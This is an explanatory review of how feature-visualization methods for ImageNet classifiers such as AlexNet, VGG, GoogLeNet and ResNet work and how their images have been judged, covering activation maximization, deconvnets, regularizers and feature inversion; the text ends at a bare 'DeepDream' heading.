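# How feature visualizations of AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet have been evaluated

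## Feature visualization and the networks it is applied to

Feature visualization is a family of methods for finding out what a part of a trained neural network responds to. A researcher picks one part, such as a single detector in a middle layer, and generates an image that makes it respond as strongly as possible. The researcher then uses the image as a picture of what that part detects. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a photograph.

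Feature visualization has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, starts from that experiment. Hubel and Wiesel had to try one image after another, but an artificial network's internal arithmetic is open to inspection, so a computer can calculate how to change an image to increase the response.

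Such pictures are among the best-known illustrations of the feature hierarchy, the claim that early layers of a network detect edges, middle layers detect textures and parts of objects, and late layers detect whole objects. Network designers have often taken some version of this claim for granted. For example, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) write in the opening paragraph of *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that deep networks "naturally integrate low/mid/high-level features". How well the pictures support the claim depends on how the networks work, how researchers make the pictures, and what counts as a good one.

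### Convolutional networks and ImageNet

A computer stores a color photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A typical input of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network passes them through a series of layers, each turning one grid of numbers into another.

The basic operation in these networks is convolution, in which a filter, a small grid of weights, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Over a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch that is black (0) in the left and middle columns and white (1) in the right, the sum is 3. The filter therefore detects vertical edges anywhere in the image.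 The network then replaces negative sums with zero. Without this step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels.

Sliding one filter over the whole image produces one grid of outputs, called a channel. A layer has many filters and therefore many channels. A filter in the second layer spans all the channels of the first, so it can combine, for example, two edges into a corner. Pooling layers between the filter layers shrink the grids, typically by keeping only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block. Many networks end in fully connected layers, where every neuron takes input from every number in the previous layer.

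A "unit" here means one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. A channel outputs a grid of numbers, so researchers usually use their average or maximum as its activation.

The receptive field of a unit is the patch of the original image that can affect its output at one position, and it grows with depth. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) points out that two stacked 3 × 3 layers cover 5 × 5 pixels and three cover 7 × 7. The same calculation for the paper's 16-layer network, including pooling, gives 40 × 40 pixels at the end of the third block of layers and 196 × 196 at the last convolutional layer. This growth guarantees a weak form of the hierarchy, since a first-layer unit receives only nine pixels and cannot recognize a dog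 from them. The architecture does not determine what later units detect, so a unit with a receptive field of 196 × 196 pixels could detect a dog or could equally well detect fur.

All the networks below were trained on the part of ImageNet used for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition's classification task, which uses photographs from Flickr and other search engines, sorted by hand into 1,000 categories, with one true label each. The 2012 edition has about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The usual scores are top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's highest-ranked label is wrong, and top-5 error, the share for which the true label is not among its five highest-ranked labels.

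The network only has to get the label right, and it can do so indirectly. For example, a unit that helps identify boats may actually detect water. The organizers added a localization task in 2011 to test whether algorithms had learned what the object itself looks like "rather than its image context".

### Four architectures

Most of the evaluations concern four designs. The parameter counts in the table (a parameter is one adjustable number, usually a weight) are for the versions in PyTorch, a widely used software library, and come from its documentation, *Models and pre-trained weights*.

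| Network | Year | Layers with weights | Parameters | Design fact that matters for visualization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 61.1 million | Large first-layer filters, 11 × 11 pixels |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | 138.4 million | Only 3 × 3 filters, in a single chain |
| GoogLeNet (Inception v1) | 2014 | 22 | 6.6 million | Filters of several sizes side by side in one layer |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 50 | 25.6 million | Connections that add a block's input to its output |

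Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It has five convolutional layers, two fully connected ones and a final layer with an output for each of the 1,000 categories. Its first-layer filters are big enough to view directly as small pictures. Many visualization studies use CaffeNet, a particular trained copy of AlexNet. Nguyen and colleagues use it for most of their examples.

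VGG-16, from Simonyan and Zisserman's group at Oxford, is deeper and more uniform than AlexNet. Its first layers have 64 channels, and the number doubles repeatedly until it reaches 512. Each layer feeds only the next one, so a deeper layer is simply one that comes later in the sequence.

GoogLeNet is less tidy. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built it from nine "Inception modules", labeled 3a to 5b. Inside a module, filters of size 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 work in parallel alongside a pooling branch, and the module places all their channels next to one another. Module 3a, for instance, outputs 256 channels: 64 from the 1 × 1 filters, 128 from the 3 × 3, 32 from the 5 × 5 and 32 from the pooling branch. Units at the same nominal depth can therefore have receptive fields of different sizes. The hierarchy entered into the design as well. Szegedy and colleagues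 expected higher layers to capture more abstract features, spread over wider areas, and argued that the share of larger filters should grow with depth. (In the channel counts they published, it rises and falls.)

Kaiming He and colleagues designed ResNet-50 after finding that adding layers to a plain network could make it worse. Their plain 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 28.5%, against 27.9% for the 18-layer one. They then added a shortcut around each block of layers, which adds the block's input *x* to the layers' result *F*(*x*). The block outputs *F*(*x*) + *x*, so its layers compute only a change to the input. With these shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%.

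The addition complicates visualization. It is done channel by channel, so the value in channel 7 after a block is the block's output for channel 7 plus that channel's previous value. He et al. also observed that the blocks' own contributions are generally small. An image made for a channel after the addition may therefore show something that a much earlier block detected, and anyone who visualizes "a unit in ResNet-50" has to specify whether the unit is inside a block or after the addition.

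Networks with the same architecture can have different units. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for ResNet-50, with top-1 accuracies of 76.1% and 80.9%. Both have the same layers, but a picture of channel 7 in one is not necessarily evidence about channel 7 in the other.

### Activation maximization

The usual way to make a feature visualization is activation maximization. The researcher looks for the image *x*\* that solves

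*x*\* = argmax [ *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) ]

Here *a*(*x*) is the activation of the chosen unit on image *x*. *R*(*x*) is a regularizer, a penalty that is large for images the researcher wants to avoid, such as noisy ones, and λ is the penalty's weight. "Argmax" means the image that maximizes the whole expression.

A computer solves this in small steps. It starts from an image of random noise, runs the network and reads off the activation. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much the activation would rise if each of the 150,528 numbers in the image went up slightly. These rates are the gradient. The computer also finds the gradient of the penalty, changes every number slightly in the direction that raises *a* − λ*R*, and repeats the process until the activation reaches a set level or it has taken a set number of steps. Training uses the same method to adjust the weights, but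 activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and changes only the image.

For example, a unit with two inputs and weights (3, 4) computes *a*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂. Among inputs of length at most 1, (1, 0) gives an activation of 3 and (0, 1) gives 4. The highest activation, 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, comes from (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the weights. Without the limit on length, there would be no best input, because doubling any input with a positive activation doubles the activation.

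A penalty can replace the limit. With *R*(*x*) = *x*₁² + *x*₂² and λ = 2.5, the maximum is again at (0.6, 0.8). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step reaches (0.3, 0.4), where the activation is 2.5, and the second reaches (0.45, 0.6), where it is 3.75. Each further step halves the remaining distance to the maximum. With λ = 1, the maximum is at (1.5, 2), which is the same pattern at higher contrast. For a linear unit, the best image is a scaled copy of the weights, and the strength of this penalty changes only its contrast.

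Deeper in the network, a unit's gradient changes as the image changes, and no formula gives the best image. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of two sums, 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ and 4*x*₁ − 3*x*₂, much as a pooling layer keeps the largest of several values. Two very different inputs, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), both give 5, while the input halfway between them gives only 2.5. Step-by-step ascent ends at one of the two inputs that give 5, depending on where it starts. A deep unit contains thousands of these larger-of-two operations.

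In practice, the problem differs from the one the toy case suggests. Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often lead to similar images, even when the unit responds to several kinds of thing. For example, one unit in CaffeNet responds to both human and lion faces, but a single image may show only one of them.

The regularizer also matters far more than in the linear case. Without one, the result is usually noise. For example, Nguyen and colleagues made an image that strongly activates CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output, and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but no person would recognize it as anything. Researchers have tried many remedies, and each affects what appears in the picture. Some penalize rough textures. Some use learned image priors, which are separate generative models that restrict the search to realistic images. Others build the image out of wave patterns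 instead of single pixels.

The choice of *a*, the quantity being maximized, also affects the image. It can be one channel, a group of channels, a whole layer or the score for a category. Raising the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, tends to raise the score for "impala" as well because the animals look alike, so the image may not show what is special to hartebeests. Maximizing the network's probability for a category favors images that distinguish that category from the others, because the probability depends on the scores for all categories.

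### Photographs and heatmaps

An alternative to synthesizing images is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most, often the top nine. The great advantage of these natural exemplars is that they are the kind of image the network was built for, but they do not show which part of the photograph matters. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the cause may be the bird or the branch. The collection may also lack the most informative image, and if the unit responds to several things, all nine photographs may show the same one.

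Synthesized images sometimes add information about what a unit detects. In a version of CaffeNet trained to recognize scenes, highlighted regions of photographs suggested that one unit detected television screens, and synthesized images indicated that it also detected people on the screens.

Unlike a feature visualization, a heatmap marks the pixels in one photograph that contributed to one prediction, so it explains a single decision and doesn't describe a unit in general. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a programming error that swaps the color channels of every image before it reaches the network. Accuracy scores and heatmaps might well look normal, but when the team trained CaffeNet on images with swapped colors, the synthesized images came out in the wrong colors, which would have exposed the error.

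### Three questions about quality

One visualization can be called "better" than another because it looks more natural, because it more accurately reflects what the unit does on photographs, or because it is more helpful to a person predicting the unit's behavior. An image can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the others.

An image's plausibility is how closely it resembles real images of the kind it should represent. People mostly judge this by eye. Nguyen and colleagues compared the results of seven methods for the same categories and found that a method of their own, which uses an image generator, gave the most natural colors and overall shapes. They call this "a subjective judgement".

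Faithfulness is how well the visualization matches the unit's behavior on ordinary images. High activation does not establish it, as the unrecognizable bell pepper shows. A natural look does not establish it either, because a strong image prior can add details that were not needed to activate the unit. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that with a powerful prior, it is unclear whether a visual feature comes from the prior, the network or both. They offer some reassurance that their own generator could also produce blurry, cut-up and wrongly colored images when the network required them.

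The pictures can be ambiguous even without a generator. Several methods produce bell pepper images that contain scattered pieces of pepper but no whole pepper. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin, or it may have learned the whole shape, but adding another patch of skin is easier when the image is changed pixel by pixel. The image alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the part of the hierarchy claim about late layers depends on the answer.

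Photographs can help test hypotheses suggested by synthesized images. Nguyen and colleagues synthesized images to make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches but no birds, which suggested that the network's captions could include a bird when there was none. An edited photograph confirmed this. They erased the bird from a photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still included a bird.

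Testing whether a visualization helps people requires experiments with people. In a forced-choice task, a participant studies visualizations of a unit and then picks which of two new images activates it more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Even a faithful visualization may not help participants choose correctly if the unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several unrelated things. For example, if a unit responds to cats and car fronts, an accurate visualization of a cat doesn't help when the two new images show cars. The score should also be compared with the score for natural exemplars, because participants might do just as well with those.

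Nguyen and colleagues warn that an image prior may suit one network better than another, and that networks of different depth often need different settings for the method to work well. So if the images for ResNet-50 look worse than those for VGG-16, the reason may be ResNet-50's units or just settings tuned on a shallower network.

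## First images of learned features in AlexNet-style networks, 2009 to 2014

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximization three years before AlexNet. It used networks with three hidden layers, trained without labels on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches cut from nature photographs. Researchers could already view a first layer by drawing its weights as a picture, but they had no equally direct method for later layers.

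Erhan and colleagues considered simply collecting the inputs that activate a unit most, but they saw no good way to decide how many to keep. So they searched among all possible images instead:

*x*\* = argmax *h*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = ρ

Here *h*(*x*) is the unit's activation, ‖*x*‖ is the norm of the image treated as a vector, and ρ is the average norm of the training images.

In the later layers, some of the digit network's units produced shapes like rough digits, and some units trained on nature patches produced gratings and corners. The team repeated the search from nine random starts per unit and mostly got the same pattern. They also fed each pattern back into the network, and it mainly activated the unit they had made it for. They concluded that higher layers combine the features of lower layers into more complex ones.

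Erhan and colleagues had no objective way to compare the method with two rival techniques, and preferred it because its results looked more interesting. When they enlarged the patches to 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single best pattern. A 12 × 12 patch has little room for an object, so the experiment could suggest that complexity grows with depth, but not that late layers detect objects.

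### Projecting an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, took a different route for ImageNet networks. They objected that activation maximization needs a careful starting point and doesn't show how much an input can vary while still activating the unit. Their method starts from real photographs and runs the network's layers in reverse, an arrangement called a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. It needs no training of its own, because it reuses the filters of the network under study. For one channel, it works as follows:

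1. Run a photograph through the network. At each max-pooling layer, store the position of the largest number in every block.
2. Keep one activation of the chosen channel and set every other number in that layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling. Suppose a 2 × 2 block held 1 and 5 in its top row and 2 and 0 below. Pooling kept the 5 and stored "top right". On the way back, the value for this block goes to the top right, and the other three places get zero.
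4. Replace negative numbers with zero.
5. Undo the filtering. Each value adds a copy of its filter, multiplied by that value, to the grid below. A value of 5 for the vertical-edge filter described earlier adds a column of −5s, a column of 0s and a column of 5s. Overlapping copies add up.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until the result is an image.

Each projection resembles a small piece of the photograph, with some structures emphasized and others missing. For each channel, Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest activations on the ImageNet validation images and printed the projections next to the matching pieces of the photographs.

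### The five layers

Much of the usual account of the feature hierarchy in ImageNet networks comes from what Zeiler and Fergus wrote about these pictures. Their network was a modified AlexNet.

| Layer | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filters viewed directly, more distinctive than AlexNet's | – |
| 2 | Corners and other combinations of edges and colors | – |
| 3 | Similar textures | Mesh patterns, text |
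| 4 | More specific to particular categories | Dog faces, birds' legs |
| 5 | Entire objects in varied poses | Keyboards, dogs |

In their 2018 survey of visualization methods, *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, Qin, Yu and colleagues described much the same sequence as typical, from edges and colored blobs in the first layer to general shapes and partial objects in later layers. They compared this sequence to the stages of the human visual system.

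Zeiler and Fergus showed a random subset of the channels in layers 2 to 5, which guards against picking only the prettiest. But they didn't count how many channels in each layer fit the description of that layer, and some of their examples don't. The nine photographs that most activated one layer-5 channel had little in common, and the projections suggested it responded to the grass in the background. In a photograph of a car, the strongest layer-5 channel responded to text, which the table lists under layer 3.

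They also had evidence for the hierarchy that did not depend on visualizations. They trained a simple classifier on the outputs of one layer at a time to sort Caltech-256, another collection of labeled photographs. Accuracy rose from 24.6% with layer 1 to 46.0% with layer 3, 65.6% with layer 5 and 71.7% with layer 7, which is fully connected. So a simple classifier can extract an object's category more easily from later layers. But these accuracies are for whole layers, and a layer of texture detectors might allow the same accuracy without any single unit that detects a whole object.

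### Repairing AlexNet's first layers

Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to find faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The projections from its second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when a grid samples an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4, meaning that each filter moved 4 pixels from one position to the next.

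Zeiler and Fergus reduced AlexNet's first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. Aliasing then disappeared from the pictures of second-layer features. On the validation images, top-5 error fell from 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet to 16.5% for the new network, and top-1 error fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

This improvement is the best evidence from the period that feature visualizations are useful for something, since anyone can check an error rate. Some of it may have another cause, however, because Zeiler and Fergus also restored connections in layers 3 to 5 that AlexNet's designers had left out when they split the network across two graphics processors. Zeiler and Fergus also diagnosed problems only in layers 1 and 2, so the improvement lends little support to the descriptions of dogs and keyboards in layer 5.

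### Class images

A month after Zeiler and Fergus, the Oxford group that later built VGG applied activation maximization to an ImageNet classifier. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a narrower relative of AlexNet with a top-5 error of 17.7%. They visualized its output neurons, where the choice of unit is easy because each neuron stands for a known category. For a category *c*, they looked for the image

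*I*\* = argmax [ *S*<sub>*c*</sub>(*I*) − λ‖*I*‖² ]

where *S*<sub>*c*</sub>(*I*) is the network's score for the category and ‖*I*‖² is the sum of the squares of all the pixel values. The penalty is the same as in the two-input example earlier, and it discourages extreme pixel values. The search started from an image of zeros. Since the team had trained the network on images centered on zero, they added the average training image to the result at the end.

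The score *S*<sub>*c*</sub> is the number that the network computes just before it turns its outputs into probabilities. The probability of category *c* is

*P*<sub>*c*</sub> = exp(*S*<sub>*c*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*S*<sub>*k*</sub>)

with the sum running over all categories. Suppose there are only two categories, goose and ostrich, with scores of 2 and 0. The probability of goose is then 88%. If the ostrich score drops to −2, the probability of goose rises to 98%, although the goose score has not changed. A search that maximizes the probability can therefore succeed by removing whatever looks like an ostrich, without adding anything that looks like a goose. Simonyan and colleagues maximized the score to keep the search on the category itself. The cost is the one described earlier for hartebeest and impala: the image may show features that similar categories share. They tried the probability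 as well and reported that the results were "not visually prominent".

That phrase is typical of how researchers judged quality in these years. Simonyan and colleagues printed images for several categories, called the visualizations understandable, and remarked that one image could capture different aspects of a category's appearance. They did not test whether people could name the category without being told. They did score their heatmap method, which was based on the gradient of the category score, but this test did not evaluate the class images. They used the heatmaps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition and had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations.

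*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, calls subjectivity a major limitation of visualization in general, because the people who inspect the pictures are typically the ones who invented the method. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new regularizers to make optimized images more recognizable than earlier ones.

Zeiler and Fergus checked their projections against the network's behavior by sliding a gray square across three photographs and recording the activity of one layer-5 channel for each. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection, and they took this as validation of their other pictures too. The test confirms that the projection comes from the right part of the photograph, but a square over a dog's face hides the eyes, fur and outline all at once, so it can't confirm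 that the projection shows the feature the channel responds to.

### Do deconvnets redraw the photograph?

Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that a deconvnet is nearly the same as a gradient calculation. The two handle filters and pooling identically and differ only in how they treat negative numbers. A gradient becomes zero at any unit the photograph did not activate in the forward pass. A deconvnet instead sets negative numbers to zero in the backward pass, whether or not the photograph activated the unit.

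Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that this difference explains why the deconvnet's pictures look so clear. They consider the clarity misleading because the deconvnet partly reconstructs the photograph, whatever category the researcher asks about. In their view, so does guided backpropagation, a later method that applies both rules for negative numbers.

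A small example shows how a network could reproduce its input without having learned anything. Suppose a patch of two pixels has values (1, 0) and four filters have weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two filters respond positively to the patch. A backward pass that adds up only those two gives (2, 0), which is the patch at twice its strength, whereas adding all four gives (0, 0).

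Guided backpropagation computes this kind of sum. An ordinary gradient also uses only the filters that responded, but it can give them weights of either sign. For example, (1, 1) minus (1, −1) is (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch. A deconvnet does not exclude filters that didn't respond, but using the stored pooling positions has nearly the same effect, because the largest number in a block usually comes from a place where the filter did respond. Nie and colleagues calculate that a deconvnet gives only noise on a network with random weights and no max-pooling. This is consistent with *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which had found that deconvnets failed to produce sharp images for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling.

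Nie and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16:

- With a photograph of a tabby cat, they started the backward pass from the scores of different categories. The deconvnet's pictures hardly changed, while the gradient's changed greatly. Measurements on 10,000 ImageNet images showed the same difference.
- They replaced all the trained weights with random ones. The deconvnet still drew the cat, with finer detail than in the trained network.
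- They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The deconvnet's picture stayed almost the same.

Training makes the convolutional layers filter out parts of the photograph, such as areas without edges, so Nie and colleagues call the reconstruction partial.

These experiments started from category scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus started from single channels in the convolutional layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a test closer to Zeiler and Fergus's in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016). They ran a photograph through AlexNet, kept the information stored during that pass fixed, and projected back from the most active neuron, a random neuron and a random mixture of neurons. The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly in deeper layers. They concluded that deconvnets are poor at characterizing individual neurons,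 especially deep ones.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove a similar reconstruction result for guided backpropagation and several related methods under weaker assumptions, but they interpret the pictures as the part of the input that the network uses for its decision. If they are right, such a picture still contains information about the network. However, the hierarchy claim requires the picture to describe one particular channel, which their interpretation would not establish.

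The objection most weakens the description of layer 5, whose channels have large receptive fields. If a channel's nine photographs show dogs, a method that partly redraws them will draw dogs, whether the channel detects a whole dog, a muzzle or just fur. The emphasized eyes and noses that Zeiler and Fergus noticed in layer 4 are doubtful for the same reason. The grass channel is harder to dismiss, since a plain copy of the photographs would have included the objects in the foreground.

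Other early results hold up better because they do not depend on projections from deep layers. These include the first-layer filters, the lower error of the repaired network, the Caltech-256 accuracies and a small experiment on parts of objects. In that experiment, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistently the outputs of layers 5 and 7 changed. On their scale, where lower means more consistent, layer 5 scored 0.069 for the left eye and 0.107 for random regions. At layer 7 the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.068 and 0.073. Images from activation maximization also avoid the problem of redrawing a photograph, because the search doesn't start from one.

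The nine photographs are also evidence of what a channel responds to, because Zeiler and Fergus chose them by activation before making any projections. If all nine show dogs, the channel responds to something that dog photographs have in common. But in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned the focus on single units. Using several methods of analyzing units, they found no difference between individual units in high layers and random combinations of those units. However, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites later evidence, from tests with labeled images, that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random combinations do.

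## Comparing AlexNet and VGG with regularized images, 2015 to 2016

In 2015 and 2016, several groups introduced stronger regularizers for activation maximization, and a group at Oxford used some of them to compare AlexNet and VGG layer by layer. A regularizer rules out some images, so it can also remove something a unit responds to.

### What each regularizer can remove

Simonyan and colleagues penalized the sum of squared pixel values, which is the α-norm penalty with α = 2. This kind of penalty raises each pixel's distance from the average to the power α and adds up the results. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) used α = 6, so doubling a pixel's distance from the average multiplies its penalty by 64 instead of 4. Ordinary pixels therefore add almost nothing to the total, and extreme ones add a lot. This stops the search from simply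 turning up the contrast, but it can also flatten real highlights and strong colors.

Total variation penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. If a pixel differs by *d*₁ from the pixel to its right and by *d*₂ from the one below, it adds

(*d*₁² + *d*₂²)<sup>β/2</sup>

to the penalty. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 10 along a row. With β = 1, a single jump costs 10, and so does a ramp of ten steps of 1. With β = 2, the jump costs 100 and the ramp still costs 10. Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated spikes in their images with β = 1. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but washed out the edges. Fur and feathers consist of many small jumps, so a strong penalty can make a fur detector look like a detector of smooth brown patches.

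Gaussian blur is an operation on the image instead of a penalty. At each step, the computer replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings and then adds the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues used it in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, along with a rule that sets a pixel to zero if it is faint or barely affects the activation. Blur removes sharp edges, and the zeroing rule can delete a background that the unit responds to weakly. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), a blur with a radius of 0.3 pixels followed every step regardless of its size, so smaller steps meant more smoothing.

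Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each optimization step. Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka introduced it at Google in 2015. A pattern remains only if it activates the unit in slightly different positions, so jitter removes noise that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid. It would also remove a real pattern that the unit detects in only one exact position.

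In 2015, Donglai Wei and colleagues proposed patch priors, which push small patches of the image toward the colors of patches from real photographs. If a unit responds most strongly to an unusual color, a patch prior can hide that.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, compared these regularizers on the same categories. They judged that total variation worked as well alone as with jitter, and that blur was just as good if they combined it with jitter and reduced the blur radius during the search. None of the regularizers prevented repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies.

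### Reconstructing a photograph from one layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi first used their penalties for feature inversion, which asks how much of a photograph a layer's output preserves. They ran a photograph *x*₀ through the network, kept only one layer's output Φ₀ = Φ(*x*₀), and searched from random noise for an image with nearly the same output:

*x*\* = argmin [ ‖Φ(*x*) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ*R*(*x*) ]

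Unlike a deconvnet, this method does not use stored pooling positions, so only the regularizer can fill in details that the layer has discarded.

They reconstructed 100 ImageNet validation photographs from the outputs of every layer of AlexNet. The table gives the error for the layers with weights. The error is the distance between a layer's outputs for the reconstruction and for the original, as a percentage of the average distance between its outputs for two different photographs.

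| Layer | Weak total variation penalty | Penalty 100 times stronger | Penalty they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 10.0% | 40.8% | 10.0% |
| conv2 | 12.4% | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| conv3 | 14.5% | 25.6% | 14.4% |
| conv4 | 14.9% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| conv5 | 12.6% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| fc6 | 12.4% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| fc7 | 12.8% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| fc8 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The last layer, fc8, has the lowest error, but it does not necessarily preserve the most information about the photograph, because the error compares layer outputs and many different pictures can match fc8's 1,000 numbers. The losses are visible in the reconstructions. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe those from the convolutional layers as faithful to the photograph, though increasingly fuzzy. From fc6 onward, the reconstructions contain parts that are similar but not identical to those in the photograph. Reconstructions of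 a flamingo from the last layers contain several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes.

This casts some doubt on the claim that late layers detect whole objects. If scattered parts of a flamingo produce nearly the same output as the whole flamingo, the layer probably records little about how the parts fit together. However, Mahendran and Vedaldi chose a strong penalty for the deeper layers partly because it made the images easier to read. With a weak penalty, the outputs matched more closely, but the images barely resembled anything natural.

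Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, extended the work to two more networks and tested the reconstructions on AlexNet in several ways:

- They reconstructed 24 photographs from 24 random starts each. Except with the strongest regularization, the error hardly varied from start to start.
- They fed the reconstructions back into the network. With a suitable penalty, more than 80% received the same label as the original photograph in most cases.
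- They showed 13 people pairs of reconstructions made with no, weak or strong regularization, and asked whose content was easier to understand. Some regularization was better than none at all four layers they tested, and strong regularization was clearly better for very deep layers.

The participants never had to name the object, so the study measured whether an image seemed readable but didn't test whether people read it correctly. It still improved on the earlier practice of printing a few images and asserting that they were understandable.

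The early layers of AlexNet have two separate groups of channels because the network was originally split across two processors. Images reconstructed from one group mainly showed color, and those from the other showed sharper edges and brightness, which fits the usual account of early layers. The deep layers of VGG-16 fit the usual account less well. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed an abstract picture from these layers, the results kept its texture but moved its edges, corners and colored patches, so deep layers preserve texture as well as objects.

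### Three networks side by side

The same study compared AlexNet with VGG-M and VGG-VD-16. VGG-VD-16 is the VGG-16 described earlier ("VD" stands for "very deep"). VGG-M has five convolutional layers, like AlexNet, but more filters. Its first-layer filters are 7 × 7 pixels with a stride of 2, the same size and stride that Zeiler and Fergus had chosen.

For activation maximization, Mahendran and Vedaldi showed images for the first few channels of each layer instead of picking the most readable ones. In VGG-M, the conv1 images showed colored edges and blobs, and the patterns became much more complex by conv3, conv4 and conv5. AlexNet's images were similar but blurrier. In VGG-16, complexity increased more gradually. The conv5 images for AlexNet and VGG-M looked about as complex as those for VGG-16's conv4_3 and conv5_1. The images for VGG-16's last two convolutional layers looked more complex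 still.

| Layer | Convolutional layers so far | Receptive field (pixels across) | Complexity, judged by eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv5 | 5 | 163 | Baseline |
| VGG-M conv5 | 5 | 139 | Similar |
| VGG-16 conv4_3 | 10 | 92 | Similar |
| VGG-16 conv5_1 | 11 | 132 | Similar |
| VGG-16 conv5_2 | 12 | 164 | Higher |
| VGG-16 conv5_3 | 13 | 196 | Higher |

Some of the gradual build-up in VGG-16 is expected, because it has 13 convolutional layers and AlexNet has five. The images for VGG-16's conv5_2 also looked more complex than those for AlexNet's conv5, even though the two layers have receptive fields of almost the same size. If that judgment is right, complexity depends on more than receptive field size, and readers can infer little about a layer's features from its number without knowing the network.

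However, Mahendran and Vedaldi made this comparison entirely by eye. They did not define complexity, score it or ask anyone else to rate it, and the 13 participants saw only reconstructions from AlexNet. In their comparison of inverted photographs, AlexNet's conv5 resembled VGG-16's conv5_1, conv5_2 and conv5_3, so the two comparisons agree only on conv5_1.

The regularization also differed between layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi set the range of the jitter to a quarter of the layer's stride, which allowed shifts of up to three pixels for AlexNet's conv5 but only one for VGG-16's conv4_3. The colors in VGG-16's pictures are hard to explain. They were unusually saturated for its convolutional layers and washed out for its category outputs. Mahendran and Vedaldi attributed both effects to the network's lack of normalization layers, which rescale activations.

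In the channels they did not select for readability, some of the patterns resembled objects or parts, but most had no obvious meaning. This may be their most important finding for the hierarchy, and it is far from Zeiler and Fergus's description of layer 5 as detecting entire objects. The images for the category outputs were easier to recognize. Those for "goose" or "tree frog" showed identifiable parts of the animal, and sometimes several copies, but in scrambled arrangements. VGG-16's images showed larger objects than the other two networks' images, with more surface detail, such as a bird's feathers or a frog's rough skin.

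### DeepDream

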